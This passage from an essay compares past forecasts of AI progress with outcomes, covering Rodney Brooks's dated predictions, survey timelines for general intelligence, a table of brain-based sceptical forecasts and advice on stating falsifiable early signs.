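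In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares this to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to bring new capabilities into use city by city and regulation by regulation. Language models faced little of that delay. Anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it, a mistake in a paragraph does less harm than a driving mistake at a junction, and nobody had to collect the training data by driving. This may be one reason forecasts have been too early for jobs in the physical world and too late for work that consists of text, though a handful of famous cases cannot establish that pattern.

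### Brooks's dated list

Rodney Brooks is one of the few sceptics to have dated his predictions. In 2018 he thought AI still lacked a hundred pieces as important to it as control was to flight. On 1 January of that year he published predictions about driverless cars, robots and space travel. For each event, he gave a year before which it would not happen, gave a year by which it would, or said it would not happen in his lifetime. He scores the predictions every New Year's Day and intends to continue until 2050.

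His cautious forecasts about cars have been more accurate than the industry's promises, though some of his dates are starting to look too late. He predicted that no city would have driverless taxis before 2032 that could pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked, even within a limited area. Waymo's service in San Francisco came close to this by 2024.

Brooks had predicted that between 2023 and 2027 AI would have a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. In January 2024 he scored this as a success because of large language models, but admitted that a year earlier he had expected the big thing to be a combination of neural networks and symbolic reasoning. Much like Kurzweil, he got the date right and the content wrong. Even the success is debatable, because language models are themselves deep neural networks.

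In his scorecard of 1 January 2026, Brooks added new forecasts, including one that robot hands in practical use would remain far clumsier than human hands beyond 2036. His reason is one of the few current claims based squarely on biology.

### Always twenty years away

People often remark that human-level AI is always about twenty years off. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 by studying 95 dated predictions from the previous sixty years. More than a third predicted it would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast, and experts were no different from amateurs. Sarma and colleagues warn that the dataset is small. Armstrong and Sotala could also only use published predictions, and a forecast of twenty years is easier to publish than one of two hundred.

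The AI Impacts surveys show a different pattern. Their date for general intelligence was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the forecast wait fell by 21 years in seven. LEAP's figures are less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence, again 24 years ahead. But the panel used a different definition, limited to non-physical work, and counted the milestone as reached only when most panellists agreed that it had been. The 2050 figure also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely.

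LEAP had already had trouble with wording. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a question that asked panellists to predict what the panel would later say. The institute corrected the report after readers noticed the error.

AI nearly reached one short-range forecast from the same round before the round closed. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had therefore made 1.6 hours of the 1.9-hour gain that the median expert expected for the year.

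### The brain-first forecasts by the three tests

The surveys don't include respondents' reasons, and the best-known brain-first forecasts come from people outside the survey samples. The table classifies these forecasts by whether the forecaster gave a date (counting "never" as a date), made a claim about language, and cited biology as the reason.

| Forecast | Date | Language | Biology | Outcome by December 2026 |
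|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armer, 1960 | None | No | Yes, as a possibility | Machines handle language, and nobody has explained how the brain does |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 and 1962 | Never | Yes | No | Wrong: language models pick the right "pen" |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | None | Yes | Yes | Wrong about digital computers |
| Pierce, 1969 | "Far away" | Yes, speech | Partly | Machines neared human accuracy after almost fifty years |
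| Hawkins, 2004 | None | In part | Yes | Wrong about language, open on intelligence |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | Yes | Yes | Talking machines came roughly on time, by another route |
| Markram, 2009 | 2019 | Yes | Yes | Missed |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011 | Not by 2045 | No | Yes | Open, with one of their three obstacles weaker |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Never, from text alone | Yes | Partly, from children | Wrong about addition, disputed on meaning |
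| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 | Never | Yes | Yes | Machines pass for people in short conversations; the rest is open |

Only Kurzweil, Markram, and Landgrebe and Smith meet all three tests. Kurzweil and Markram were optimists who thought that people would soon understand or copy the brain. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore the only clear example, with a checkable date, of the belief that language needs the brain and is therefore far off. Dreyfus would be a second if he had named a year. Many others held similar beliefs, but they usually left out the date, the language or the biology.

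The choice of rows also affects the result, because people remember confident forecasts that failed and forget sceptics who were right. Anyone who doubted in 1970 that machines would translate well within forty years was right, but nobody quotes them now. Bar-Hillel's "never" held for around half a century. Most forecasters on the list gave several reasons at once, so a failure seldom shows which reason was wrong. Four of the ten rows remain open or disputed in part, and one may stay open until 2045. A count of wins and losses would therefore mean very little, and the table is more useful for its gaps.

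### How to write a forecast that can fail

Anyone who claims that a machine ability must wait for a feature of the brain or body should say in advance what the feature is, why no substitute would do, and which early result would prove the claim wrong. Dreyfus identified a feature well, the tolerance of ambiguity, but assumed that nothing could substitute for it. Bar-Hillel came closest to doing all three with his sentence about the box in the pen. A program that kept choosing the right meaning in sentences it had never seen would prove him wrong, and the Winograd schemas later tested something close to that.

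In a September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that robots would not become dexterous by watching videos of people, as several companies hoped, because dexterity requires touch and video does not record force. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light contact, and people use them constantly to adjust their grip. It would be early evidence against him if a robot without touch sensors, trained mainly on video, could button unfamiliar shirts about as quickly as a person. If that happened in 2028, it would undermine his reasoning eight years before his forecast date of 2036, and people could stop relying on that date.

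An early sign has to test the mechanism behind a forecast, not just the forecaster's accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about distant risks, so a good record over three years is little help in choosing whom to believe about 2100. Forecasters also need to state beforehand, as a number, how far the sign would change their confidence. Otherwise they can always decide afterwards that it was minor. Brooks might say that the shirt-buttoning robot would cut his confidence in his 2036 forecast from 90 per cent to 40, and anyone could then score both figures.
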